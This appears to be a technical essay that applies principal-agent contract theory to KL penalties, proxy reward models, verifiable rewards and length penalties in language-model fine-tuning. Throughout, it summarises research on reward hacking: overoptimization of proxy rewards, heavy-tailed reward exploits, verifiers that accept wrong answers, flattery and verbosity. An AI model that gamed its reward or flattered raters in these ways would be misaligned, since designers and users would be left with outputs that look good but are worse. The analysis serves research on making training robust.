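In the standard model with linear pay, the effort cost coefficient k does not depend on the noise variance σ², and the best rate of pay is 1/(1 + ρkσ²), where ρ measures the agent's aversion to risk. More noise calls for weaker incentives because the agent needs compensation for the risk. When k = β/σ², the noise cancels and the best rate becomes 1/(1 + ρβ), because the effort cost of shifting output falls as the noise grows. A policy that maximises average reward is not averse to risk, so ρ is zero, the best rate is 1 whatever β is, and this reason for weak incentives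 does not apply to training.

The match with quadratic effort is exact only for Brownian noise. Misumi and colleagues also allow for sudden jumps, such as natural disasters, and the cost of changing how often these happen is not quadratic. If an event normally happens once a year, doubling its rate costs 0.39 nats a year, halving it costs 0.15, and preventing it altogether costs 1. Under a quadratic cost, doubling the rate would cost as much as preventing the event.

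### What changes for the principal

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats two models as equivalent only if a mapping between them preserves the value of each strategy, and therefore the solutions. The agent's side of the comparison meets this criterion because a risk-neutral agent with a KL cost and a policy trained to the optimum under a KL penalty solve the same problem. The principal's side fails to meet it for several reasons.

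In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the designer chooses the cost function as well as the reward, whereas in most contract models the cost is a fact about the agent. *Optimal technology design* (Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent who designs his own costs before the principal offers a contract. If he made the best output, worth 1, free to produce, the principal would get it without paying him, so he makes it artificially costly. He and the principal each end up with 1/e, or about 0.37, and the remaining 0.26 is spent on effort that he made necessary.

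A principal who could design the agent's costs would set the cost of the best output to zero and keep the whole value. A designer training a policy can do the equivalent by setting the penalty coefficient β to zero. Many choose a positive β instead, so the penalty must serve some purpose that the contract model leaves out.

The free action is also different, because it is to imitate π0 rather than to do nothing. The reward needed for a given result therefore depends on how the model already behaves. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. At β = 1, the reward for the neutral response must be 2.20 higher to produce an even split, whereas a model that already splits evenly needs no difference in reward.

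Finally, wages reduce the principal's profit, but a designer can raise rewards without giving anything up. In the debt example, the principal therefore pays only for C, and the average value of the output is 0.96. A designer with the same β can set the reward equal to the full value of each response and get an average of 1.62. Doubling the rewards would raise the average further, and the only possible loss to the designer would be the extra divergence from π0.

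### Whether divergence is a real loss

The best reward depends on whether the objective counts the KL cost. In the political example, Wang and colleagues suppose that the user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With those values as rewards and β = 1, the policy gives the neutral response 23% of the time, for an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that share to 69% and the average value to 1.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewarding a model with the user's true utility is suboptimal.

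That conclusion assumes that the designer loses nothing from divergence. The first policy is 0.07 nats from the base model and the second is 1.00. If the designer lost 1 per nat, the first would be worth 1.16 and the second 0.69. The best rewards would then be the true utilities, because the policy would be maximising exactly what the designer wanted. The two policies are equally good for the designer at a loss of about 0.49 per nat. More generally, if the designer loses δ per nat, the best reward is the true value multiplied by β/δ, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Wang and colleagues leave this loss out of the designer's objective, but they cap the rewards because they warn that large divergences can cause reward hacking and incoherent text.

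*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the two usual reasons for the KL penalty, preventing reward hacking and preserving linguistic competence. Less fluent answers would be a loss, but KL divergence measures that loss crudely. If π0 splits its answers evenly between two equally good phrasings, a policy that always uses one of them has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from π0, although no single answer is worse. A policy that raises the probability of a disastrous response from one in a million to one in a hundred has a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

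Training might also damage skills on tasks outside the training set. For example, a model trained on mathematics could become worse at translation. The penalty is computed only on the training prompts, so it limits this damage indirectly, by restraining changes to parameters that both tasks share.

The last possibility is that the designer trusts the reward less for unfamiliar behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends letting the policy move enough to improve behaviour, but not so far that training optimises the proxy reward outside the domain where it is reliable. On this view, divergence indicates a possible loss, and the right β depends on how accurate the reward is.

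This argument supports only part of the KL penalty. If r overstates V by a certain amount for each response, the average overstatement weights those amounts by the policy's probabilities. One term of the KL divergence, the average of −log π0(y), has the same form and is large when the policy often gives responses that are rare under π0. This term makes sense as a discount for unreliability if reward models overrate unusual text. The other term subtracts the policy's entropy, so the penalty favours spreading probability over many responses. A designer who cares only about average true value has no reason to favour that spread, though one who wants variety does, as Korbak and colleagues argue.

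Some evidence suggests that moderate departures reduce fluency only slightly. On one set of tests, Wang and colleagues raised the average reward from 2.95 to 3.40, while measured coherence went from 0.64 to 0.66 and measured diversity from 0.79 to 0.81. They steered the model as it wrote and did not retrain it, so the result provides little evidence about lost skills. Weak KL penalties have worked well in mathematics, which suggests that the real loss is small there too.

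## Weak incentives when the reward is an imperfect measure

The coefficient β controls how strongly a policy responds to its reward. Contract theory gives several reasons to keep that response weak when the measure of performance is poor. Some depend on traits a policy lacks, such as risk aversion. Others depend mainly on how the proxy reward r relates to the true value V, so they are more likely to apply to training.

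### Why employers hold back

In the standard model with linear pay, a firm should use weaker incentives when its performance measure is noisy, because it must pay a risk-averse worker extra to bear the uncertainty. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports disappointing evidence from the standard test of this theory, which is whether firms use less incentive pay in more uncertain environments.

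A policy trained to maximise average reward is risk-neutral, so this reason for weak incentives doesn't apply. Suppose a grader randomly adds or subtracts a point each time it scores a response. The errors average out and the best policy stays the same, although training needs more samples to find it. Consistent errors do matter. If the grader always scores one particular response a point too high, the policy can raise its average reward by giving that response more often.

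Tasks can also compete for a worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure. In the main version of the model, the cost of effort depends only on the total across all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the rest. A teacher who would happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, however he divides them, will spend all 40 on test preparation if he is offered a bonus for test scores, however small. If pupils need both kinds of teaching, the school does best to offer no bonus. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that incentives for a task become less desirable as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure.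 They add that the argument does not require the worker to be risk-averse.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by the risk they impose and how far they distort behaviour. In a simple example of distortion without risk, one unit of teaching adds 1 to both a pupil's learning and the test score, while one unit of coaching in exam tricks adds 1 only to the score. Effort of a on either activity costs a²/2. If the school pays b per point, the teacher puts b into each activity, which produces learning worth b at a total cost of b². The net gain, b − b², is largest at b = 1/2. A rate of 1 would be best if the test measured only learning, but here the cost of the effort spent on tricks cancels the entire net gain from teaching.

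For any number of activities, let f be what a unit of each one adds to true value and g what it adds to the measure. The best rate, which is Baker's rule without the term for risk, is

b = Σ f·g / Σ g²

Activities that the measure wrongly counts increase the denominator and lower the best rate. Activities that it leaves out don't affect the rate, because their g is zero. If learning also depended on encouragement, which the test didn't measure, the best rate would still be 1/2, provided that effort on encouragement had a separate cost. Omissions weaken the best incentive only when activities share a cost, as they do for Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher.

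### A normally distributed reward

Suppose that across the responses π0 gives to a prompt, V and r follow a joint normal distribution. Let σV and σr be their standard deviations and ρ their correlation, and measure both from their averages under π0. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by exp(r/β). For a normal distribution, this moves the centre and leaves the spread alone. The average reward rises by σr²/β, and the other two quantities are

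E[V] = ρ · σV · σr / β

KL = σr² / (2β²)

With both standard deviations equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the results are these:

| β | Mean reward | Mean true value | KL | True value less 0.25 per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 4 | 32 | −4 |

Half of every gain in the reward is spurious here, so the reward is a poor measure of true value, V. Yet V doubles each time β halves, so a designer who cares only about V should make the incentives as strong as possible. A lower correlation between the reward and V makes training less productive but doesn't change this advice.

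The two formulas combine into E[V] = ρ · σV · √(2 · KL), so both reward and true value rise with the square root of the KL divergence. In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported roughly this pattern for reward in training on human feedback.

### Baker's rule under a KL penalty

The last column of the table assumes that each nat of divergence costs the designer 0.25, perhaps in lost fluency or lost skills. With that loss, weak incentives become worthwhile, and β = 0.5 is best. If the loss is c per nat, the designer wants to maximise E[V] − c · KL, and the best incentive strength is

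1/β = Cov(V, r) / (c · Var r)

This is Baker's rule with c/β as the rate of pay. Each response corresponds to an activity, and the proportional change in its probability corresponds to the effort spent on it. For small departures from π0, the KL penalty is β/2 times the average squared effort, and the policy's effort on response y is (r(y) − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the average reward under π0. Effort therefore rises in proportion to what is measured, as the teacher's did. The covariance of V and r and the variance of r replace the two sums in Baker's formula.

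If the reward equals true value, the rule gives β = c. If the reward also includes an independent error that is fixed for each response and has the same variance as true value, the rule gives β = 2c. The error therefore halves the best incentive strength, even though the policy is not risk-averse. The policy can select on this error, unlike the random grading noise above, and doing so adds divergence without adding value.

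All of this depends on c. In Baker's model, the principal has to compensate the worker for effort, so effort spent on exam tricks is always a waste. Divergence is a waste only if the designer loses something by it, and there is little evidence that the loss is large. If the reward's covariance with V is positive, the best incentive strength grows without limit as c approaches zero, however distorted the reward is.

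### Whether unrewarded qualities suffer

Rewarding one task can crowd out another only if the two are linked, and a KL penalty does not link them. Suppose that under π0 half of responses are accurate and half are polite, with the two qualities independent. The designer gives a reward of 1 for accuracy and nothing for politeness. The best policy multiplies the probability of every accurate response by the same factor, whether it is polite or rude. At β = 1, accuracy rises to 73% and politeness stays at 50%, as it would for any other β.

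In general, the trained policy changes how often each level of reward occurs but keeps the proportions of π0 within each level. An unrewarded quality therefore changes only if it was already associated with the reward. Suppose that under π0 only 20% of accurate responses are polite, against 80% of inaccurate ones. Rewarding only accuracy at β = 1 then cuts politeness from 50% to 36%. This drop comes from the correlation in the reference policy, although it resembles the crowding out that limited attention causes. If the correlation were positive, politeness would increase without being rewarded.

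Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive crowding out from a fixed effort budget. Their agent divides this budget among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent acts on a blend of the reward's weights and the designer's own, so an unmeasured dimension gets some weight but too little. For example, suppose there are two equally valuable dimensions, one of them unmeasured, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the budget is 10. If the reward's weights and the designer's have equal influence on the agent, the measured dimension has a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one 0.5. The agent then spends 8 on the measured dimension and 2 on the unmeasured one, for a total value of 4.24, whereas the best division, an even split, would give 4.47.

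Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is an equilibrium that no training method can avoid. They propose a distortion index, the ratio of a quality's weight in the agent's behaviour to its true weight, which a designer could estimate before deployment by differentiating the reward model. If human raters reward pleasing answers too generously relative to accurate ones, the index predicts flattery. They argue that, for agents with tools, the number of qualities worth checking grows with the number of pairs of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so checks that grow only in proportion to the number of tools cover a shrinking share of those qualities.

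The conclusion about crowding out depends on the assumption of a limited budget. Computation is finite, but two qualities compete for it only if improving one uses up resources the other needs. Checking facts may leave less room for explaining them, especially under a cap on tokens, whereas a polite tone takes almost no resources. Wang and Huang also compare the agent with an ideal allocation rather than with its behaviour before training, so a quality can fall short of the ideal without getting worse. In the independent case above, politeness stays at 50% although the designer would have liked more. The designer misses a possible improvement, but has no reason to weaken the reward for accuracy.

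Where qualities do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and giving another employee the rest. DeepSeek-AI's use of different penalty strengths in different domains similarly allows strong incentives in mathematics and weaker ones elsewhere, but the split is only partial because training in every domain updates the same parameters.

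### When more reward stops helping

For any distribution, the rate at which true value rises with 1/β equals the covariance of V and r under the current policy. If the distribution is normal, this covariance is the same at every β, so true value keeps rising as 1/β increases. With other distributions, the covariance can shrink as the policy changes, and true value falls if the covariance becomes negative.

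The earlier example, with responses A, B and C and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows how this happens. Suppose that C only looks good to the reward model, and that the true values are 0, 1 and 0. Mean true value is then the probability of B. It starts at 0.20 under π0, rises to 0.25 at β = 2 and 0.27 at β = 1, then drops to 0.19 at β = 0.5 and approaches 0 as β does. It peaks at a β of about 1.03. The reward looks sound under π0 because most of the variation is between A and the other two responses. As training makes A rare, the choice is mostly between B and C, and C has the higher reward even though B is better. Weak incentives are therefore best here, even if the designer has no other reason to limit divergence from π0.

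Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of decline in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy on each proxy and tracked its gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

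gold = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants (b is no longer a rate of pay). The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its height is b · d. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the peak is 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 55 nats. Whatever the constants, the gold score returns to its starting point at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall described by *a* to ordinary noise in the proxy. Independent noise like that in the normal example would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. They attribute the decline, and so most of *b*, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn to reward length because longer answers were better throughout its training data, and continue to do so after extra length stops helping.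 Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the policy could diverge further before the gold score fell. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, as theory predicts, because the best policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold score. In this setting, weak incentives were valuable, and limiting the number of training steps provided them as well as the KL penalty did. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be sensitive to their training settings.

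A designer can also improve the measure during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of collecting fresh human feedback and training a new reward model would add b · d · log k to the gold score. If the formula held exactly, four rounds would quadruple both the peak gold score and the distance d at which it occurs. They expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, but some improvement is plausible because each new reward model is trained on the kind of response that the policy now gives.

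Methods without a separate reward model show the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies direct preference optimization and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. This makes it less likely that the decline is specific to one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

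*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The fit was close (R² of 97% to 99%) in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On this account, performance follows the square-root pattern of the normal example until K reaches roughly log M, after which further divergence adds nothing. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises log M only from 11.5 to 13.8, so, ignoring constants, the useful incentive strength rises by about 10%.

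### Rare responses with very large rewards

A KL penalty does little to restrain a policy when a few rare responses have enormous rewards. Suppose π0 gives one response once in a million times, and a faulty grader awards it 10,000 points, while ordinary responses earn a few points each. A policy that gives that response 1% of the time gains about 100 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, the same as for the disastrous response in the earlier example. No value of β deals with this well, because a β high enough to suppress the overrated response also prevents the policy from learning anything useful. At β = 1,000, ordinary differences in reward have almost no influence on the policy, yet it still gives the overrated response about 2% of the time.

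Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the reward under π0 is heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. The policy in the proof gives responses with rewards above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. In the earlier formulas, the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

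If true value is light-tailed, these policies are no better than π0, because a vanishing divergence leaves too little room to improve. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They do not claim that training must end there, since a policy with a large divergence can also earn a huge reward and might have high true value. But they think the bad outcome is more likely with a hard limit on divergence, or with a controller that aims for a fixed divergence, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once the policy reaches the permitted divergence, it can still increase its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary outputs fall.

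The outlook is much better when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of true value, and true value is unbounded, then true value grows without limit as β falls. The normal example meets these conditions.

Independence is a strong condition, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. In one of their examples, true value has a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for very good and very bad responses, and has a normal error with a variance of 4 for those within one standard deviation of the average. At low β, the highest rewards nearly all go to middling responses with lucky errors. Under a KL penalty, the mean true value then cannot pass 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the weighting by exp(r/β) favours the top of the middling range. Their point holds either way.)

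To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used the Starling 7B-alpha reward model to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They also scored random strings of tokens with Starling and a smaller reward model. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for strings that Starling would overrate, the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. The reward models were small and the search was far from exhaustive, so a stronger search might find more. Still, the results suggest that heavy tails do not explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and value, as in the example of response C.

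Capping the reward removes heavy tails altogether but may introduce a new error. For example, the true value for an agent that trades shares includes rare, huge gains and losses, and a capped reward would teach the agent to ignore them.

### Penalising the squared change

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which for a single prompt is

χ²(π, π0) = Σ (π(y) − π0(y))² / π0(y)

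Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a χ² of about 100. Because the numerator is squared, large increases in the probability of rare responses incur a very large penalty.

The case for this penalty is that it guarantees an improvement in true value. Put V and r in standard units, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under π0. The reward then equals ρ times true value plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that has no correlation with true value under π0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error by more than √χ². So if the gain in reward exceeds √(1 − ρ²) · √χ², the excess must come from true value:

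gain in V ≥ [ gain in r − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² ] / ρ

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty coefficient as σr · √(1 − ρ²) in the reward's original units. The coefficient is zero for a perfect proxy and increases as the correlation weakens. The approach is based on a definition of reward hacking, also described in the paper, under which a policy hacks a correlated proxy if it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

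In the faulty-grader example, the error has a standard deviation of about 10 under π0, and √χ² is also about 10. The penalty is therefore about 100, which cancels the whole gain in reward. With a KL penalty, β would have to be about 1,200 to do the same.

Relying on the guarantee makes training conservative. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.5, it covers only β above about 1.35, although true value keeps rising however far β is lowered. The designer must also know or guess how well the proxy correlates with a true value that nobody can compute.

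*Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This matters because a slight change in an agent's actions can lead to very different states. In benchmark environments designed to provoke reward hacking, penalties on the occupancy measure gave higher true reward than penalties on the action probabilities in every case. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

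### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A verifiable reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so it cannot have heavy tails. It can still be wrong, for example when a program passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. With such a reward, the policy for a single prompt keeps π0's relative probabilities within the accepted responses and within the rejected ones, so the average true value of each group is fixed. β controls only how often the policy gives an accepted response. A moderate β is therefore never best. β should be as low as possible if accepted responses are better on average than rejected ones, and the designer should not train on that prompt at all if they are worse.

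A weak incentive can be best when prompts share a β. Suppose on one prompt every accepted answer is worth 1, and π0 gives an accepted answer half the time. On a second prompt, the verifier accepts only a harmful answer worth −1, which π0 gives 1% of the time. All rejected answers are worth 0. The average value across the two prompts is 0.25 under π0, peaks at 0.41 when β is about 0.44, and falls towards 0 as β approaches 0. The weak incentive works here because, as β is lowered, the common good answer becomes likely well before the rare bad one does.

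In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how closely training follows this theory. They used a small transformer and 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each problem. At the KL optimum, wrong answers should make up the same share of accepted answers as in the base model, about 13%, whatever β is.

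Without a penalty, training departed from that prediction, and it did better in the condition where each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem. There, training cut the wrong share to about 2.5% and accuracy reached 0.978. The problems share parameters, so training against a wrong answer on the problems where it was rejected also made it less likely on the problem where it was accepted. A penalty with β = 0.3 returned the wrong share to its starting level, and accuracy fell to 0.821. With the base model's mix of accepted answers, accuracy could not have passed about 0.87, so the mix explains roughly two-thirds of the loss. The rest comes from the weaker incentive to give acceptable answers. At β = 0.3, an acceptable answer that the base model gives 5% of the time rises only to 60%.

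When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, parameter sharing had the opposite effect. Under GRPO with no KL penalty, the share of wrong answers rose by 66 percentage points. A strong KL penalty should prevent that rise, since it keeps the policy close to the base model's mix of answers. The model is tiny and Li and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how large these effects are in real systems. They show that a KL penalty can preserve a bad mix of answers as well as a good one.

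In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reach a similar conclusion theoretically. They show that if training starts at π0 and follows the exact gradient, the divergence cannot exceed (1 − p0)/β, where p0 is the initial acceptance rate. The probability of an accepted error can then change by at most the square root of half the divergence. If p0 is 0.5, a β of 10 limits that change to 16 percentage points, a β of 1 limits it to 50 points, and a β of 0.1 gives no useful limit. The bound limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so accepted errors could rise or fall.

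A better-designed penalty could not determine from the same information which direction of update reduces errors, either. Suppose the verifier accepts the same responses in two worlds, but the correct and wrong ones among them are swapped. Training produces identical records in both, so any adjustment based on those records that reduces errors in one world reduces correct answers in the other. Moya and colleagues therefore have people or better tools check some of the accepted responses, then use the results to steer each update away from known errors without slowing the rise in acceptance.

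One experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B on a digit-replacement task, where the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer and each prompt contained a tempting wrong answer. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With further checks on every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, and with checks on a quarter of them, 95.2% were.

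## Length penalties: a price on each token

A length penalty reduces the reward according to how many tokens the policy writes. Of the penalties that designers add, it most resembles a worker's effort cost. An empty response minimizes the penalty regardless of how the reference policy π0 behaves, so the policy avoids the penalty by doing nothing, as an idle worker avoids effort, rather than by imitating π0. The penalty also partly reflects a real expense, because every token takes computing power and time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by DeepSeek-AI, identifies the number of output tokens as a key determinant of what a model costs to run.

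A reward based only on correctness does not account for the number of tokens a model uses. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, therefore gains from any extra working that makes a correct answer even slightly more likely.

### Saving compute and correcting the reward

Length penalties also have an older purpose, which is to curb verbosity. *ODIN* (2024), which studies training on human preferences, calls verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy then produces longer answers that are no better.

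A length penalty can correct a reward model's bias toward long responses. Suppose the model overrates a response of true value V by b for each of its L tokens, so that r = V + bL, and each token costs the designer c in compute. The designer wants to maximize V − cL, which equals r − (b + c)L, so the penalty per token should be λ = b + c. When an answer key supplies the reward, b is zero and λ should equal c. When a reward model supplies it, λ can be far above c without distorting anything. The school in Baker's example had to weaken its incentives because it could not tell coaching from teaching, but a designer can count tokens exactly, and so can remove this error without weakening the rest of the incentive.

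Finding b is harder, because it need not be constant. According to *ODIN*, the relation between reward and length can keep shifting during training as the policy's responses change. *ODIN* trains a reward model with two outputs, one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and uses only the second in reinforcement learning. The paper compared policies at equal average length, since the language models that judged them may also favour long answers. A flat penalty gave better results than the uncorrected reward, and the two-output model gave the best results.

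### When the policy stops

With a verifiable reward, the question is how much reasoning a given price allows. Suppose the policy's accuracy on a task after L tokens is 1 − exp(−L/τ), where τ measures difficulty. After τ tokens the policy is right 63% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and each token costs λ, the average reward is

1 − exp(−L/τ) − λL

One more token raises accuracy by exp(−L/τ)/τ. The policy gains by continuing until that figure falls to λ, so it stops at

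L = τ · ln( 1/(λτ) )

with an accuracy of 1 − λτ. If λτ is 1 or more, even the first token costs more than it adds, and the policy does best to write no reasoning at all.

| λ | Easy task (τ = 200) | Hard task (τ = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 644 tokens, 96% right | 1,833 tokens, 60% right |
| 0.0004 | 505 tokens, 92% right | 446 tokens, 20% right |
| 0.0006 | 424 tokens, 88% right | no tokens, 0% right |

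Tripling the per-token penalty lowers the score on the easy task by 8 points and on the hard task to zero. The model gives up on the hard task because a flat penalty is as large for the first token as for the thousandth. The worker on piece rates never gave up, because his first unit of effort was almost no burden to him.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses the same stopping condition to justify its design. DeepSeek-AI trained one model at several levels of effort, each requested as a number in the prompt, and made the penalty per token fall exponentially as that number rises. Under the formula above, dividing λ by a fixed factor always adds the same number of tokens to a given task, so length should rise steadily with requested effort. The report presents this as a local approximation, but the results fit it fairly well. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on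 eight benchmarks. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100 and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the model already did well, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. When the model worked as a programming agent, more effort always meant more tokens, but success rates had plateaus and dips.

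DeepSeek-AI also caps the total deduction, which changes the policy's best strategy on hard tasks. At λ = 0.0006, a cap of 0.5 takes effect after 833 tokens, and later tokens add no further penalty. On the easy task, the policy still does best to stop at 424 tokens, for an average reward of 0.63. On the hard task, it now does best to accept the full 0.5 deduction and continue. After 8,000 tokens it is right 98% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.48, whereas without the cap it would have given up. The cap restores the incentive to work on hard tasks, but it leaves the policy no reason to save tokens on them.

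### Targets, limits and rankings

Instead of a flat price, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, use a target. The prompt asks for n tokens of thinking, and the reward is

1[correct] − λ · |n − L|

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set λ to 0.0003. This reward also charges for stopping early. If the target is 2,000 tokens and the policy needs only 400, an answer at that point loses 0.48, so padding pays. The charge is for departing from a reference length, which makes it closer in kind to a KL penalty than to an effort cost. A second version treats n as a maximum:

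1[correct] · clip( λ(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1 )

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit gets a reward of 0.5, a shorter one gets more, and a wrong one gets nothing at any length. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the exact version scored about 1% below the same model trained without length control. The maximum version matched that model's score, sometimes with half as many tokens as the exact version. Lengths were within about 3% of the target on mathematics but 20% to 40% off on other subjects.

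A length penalty can also apply only to long responses. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies no penalty for the first 16,384 tokens, then increases it linearly until it reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. The aim was more to reduce noise in the reward than to save tokens, because sound reasoning that hit the limit had previously received the same punishment as bad reasoning. Adding the gradual penalty to the training recipe raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 38% to 41%.

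*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer Moonshot, compares each response with others sampled for the same problem. If the shortest has Lmin tokens and the longest Lmax, each response gets a length score of

s = 0.5 − (L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin)

Training adds s to the reward for every right answer, but adds it to the reward for a wrong answer only when s is negative, so a wrong answer never gets a bonus for being short. Moonshot applied the penalty only after an initial phase of training without it. A version of the model trained for short answers scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, using an average of 3,272 tokens.

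Ranking spares the designer from choosing a penalty per token, but the penalty then depends on the group. If the lengths run from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, an extra token lowers the reward by 0.0005. If they run from 1,000 to 1,100, it lowers the reward by 0.01. Because answers are rewarded for being shorter than the others in the group, as in a sales contest, the pressure to shorten them continues until they start to be wrong.

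Researchers disagree about whether length should affect the reward for wrong answers. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that Moonshot's design also pushes wrong answers to be shorter, and could make reward hacking worse. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared the options on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that rewarding brevity only in right answers gave higher accuracy and shorter output. The paper's explanation is that rewarding short wrong answers can make them look about as good as long right ones.

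*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that earlier work did not explain why such rewards also resist collapse, in which the policy stops trying. The stopping example suggests part of the reason. If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, the average reward is accuracy times (1 − λL). Giving up is then never best, because any short attempt earns more than the zero reward for giving up. At λ = 0.0006, the policy writes about 750 tokens on the hard task and gets 31% right, compared with 0% under the flat penalty. On the easy task, it writes about 400 tokens and gets 86% right, much as before.

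### Prices that depend on difficulty

Many recent designs penalize length less on hard problems. *ERR+* (2026) argues that an absolute penalty is too harsh on these problems because they naturally need longer answers. It uses the average length in a group of samples as a proxy for difficulty and penalizes each response by how far it exceeds that average. Other designs use the solve rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are correct. *PACE* (2026) ties the penalty to this rate, as does the Adaptive Length Penalty that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes only responses near the length limit, as Yu and colleagues do. It multiplies the penalty by a power of the solve rate for correct answers and by a fixed fraction for wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards brevity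 only on problems that the model mostly solves. This made responses much shorter with almost no loss of performance, whereas a tighter limit on sampled length shortened them only slightly.

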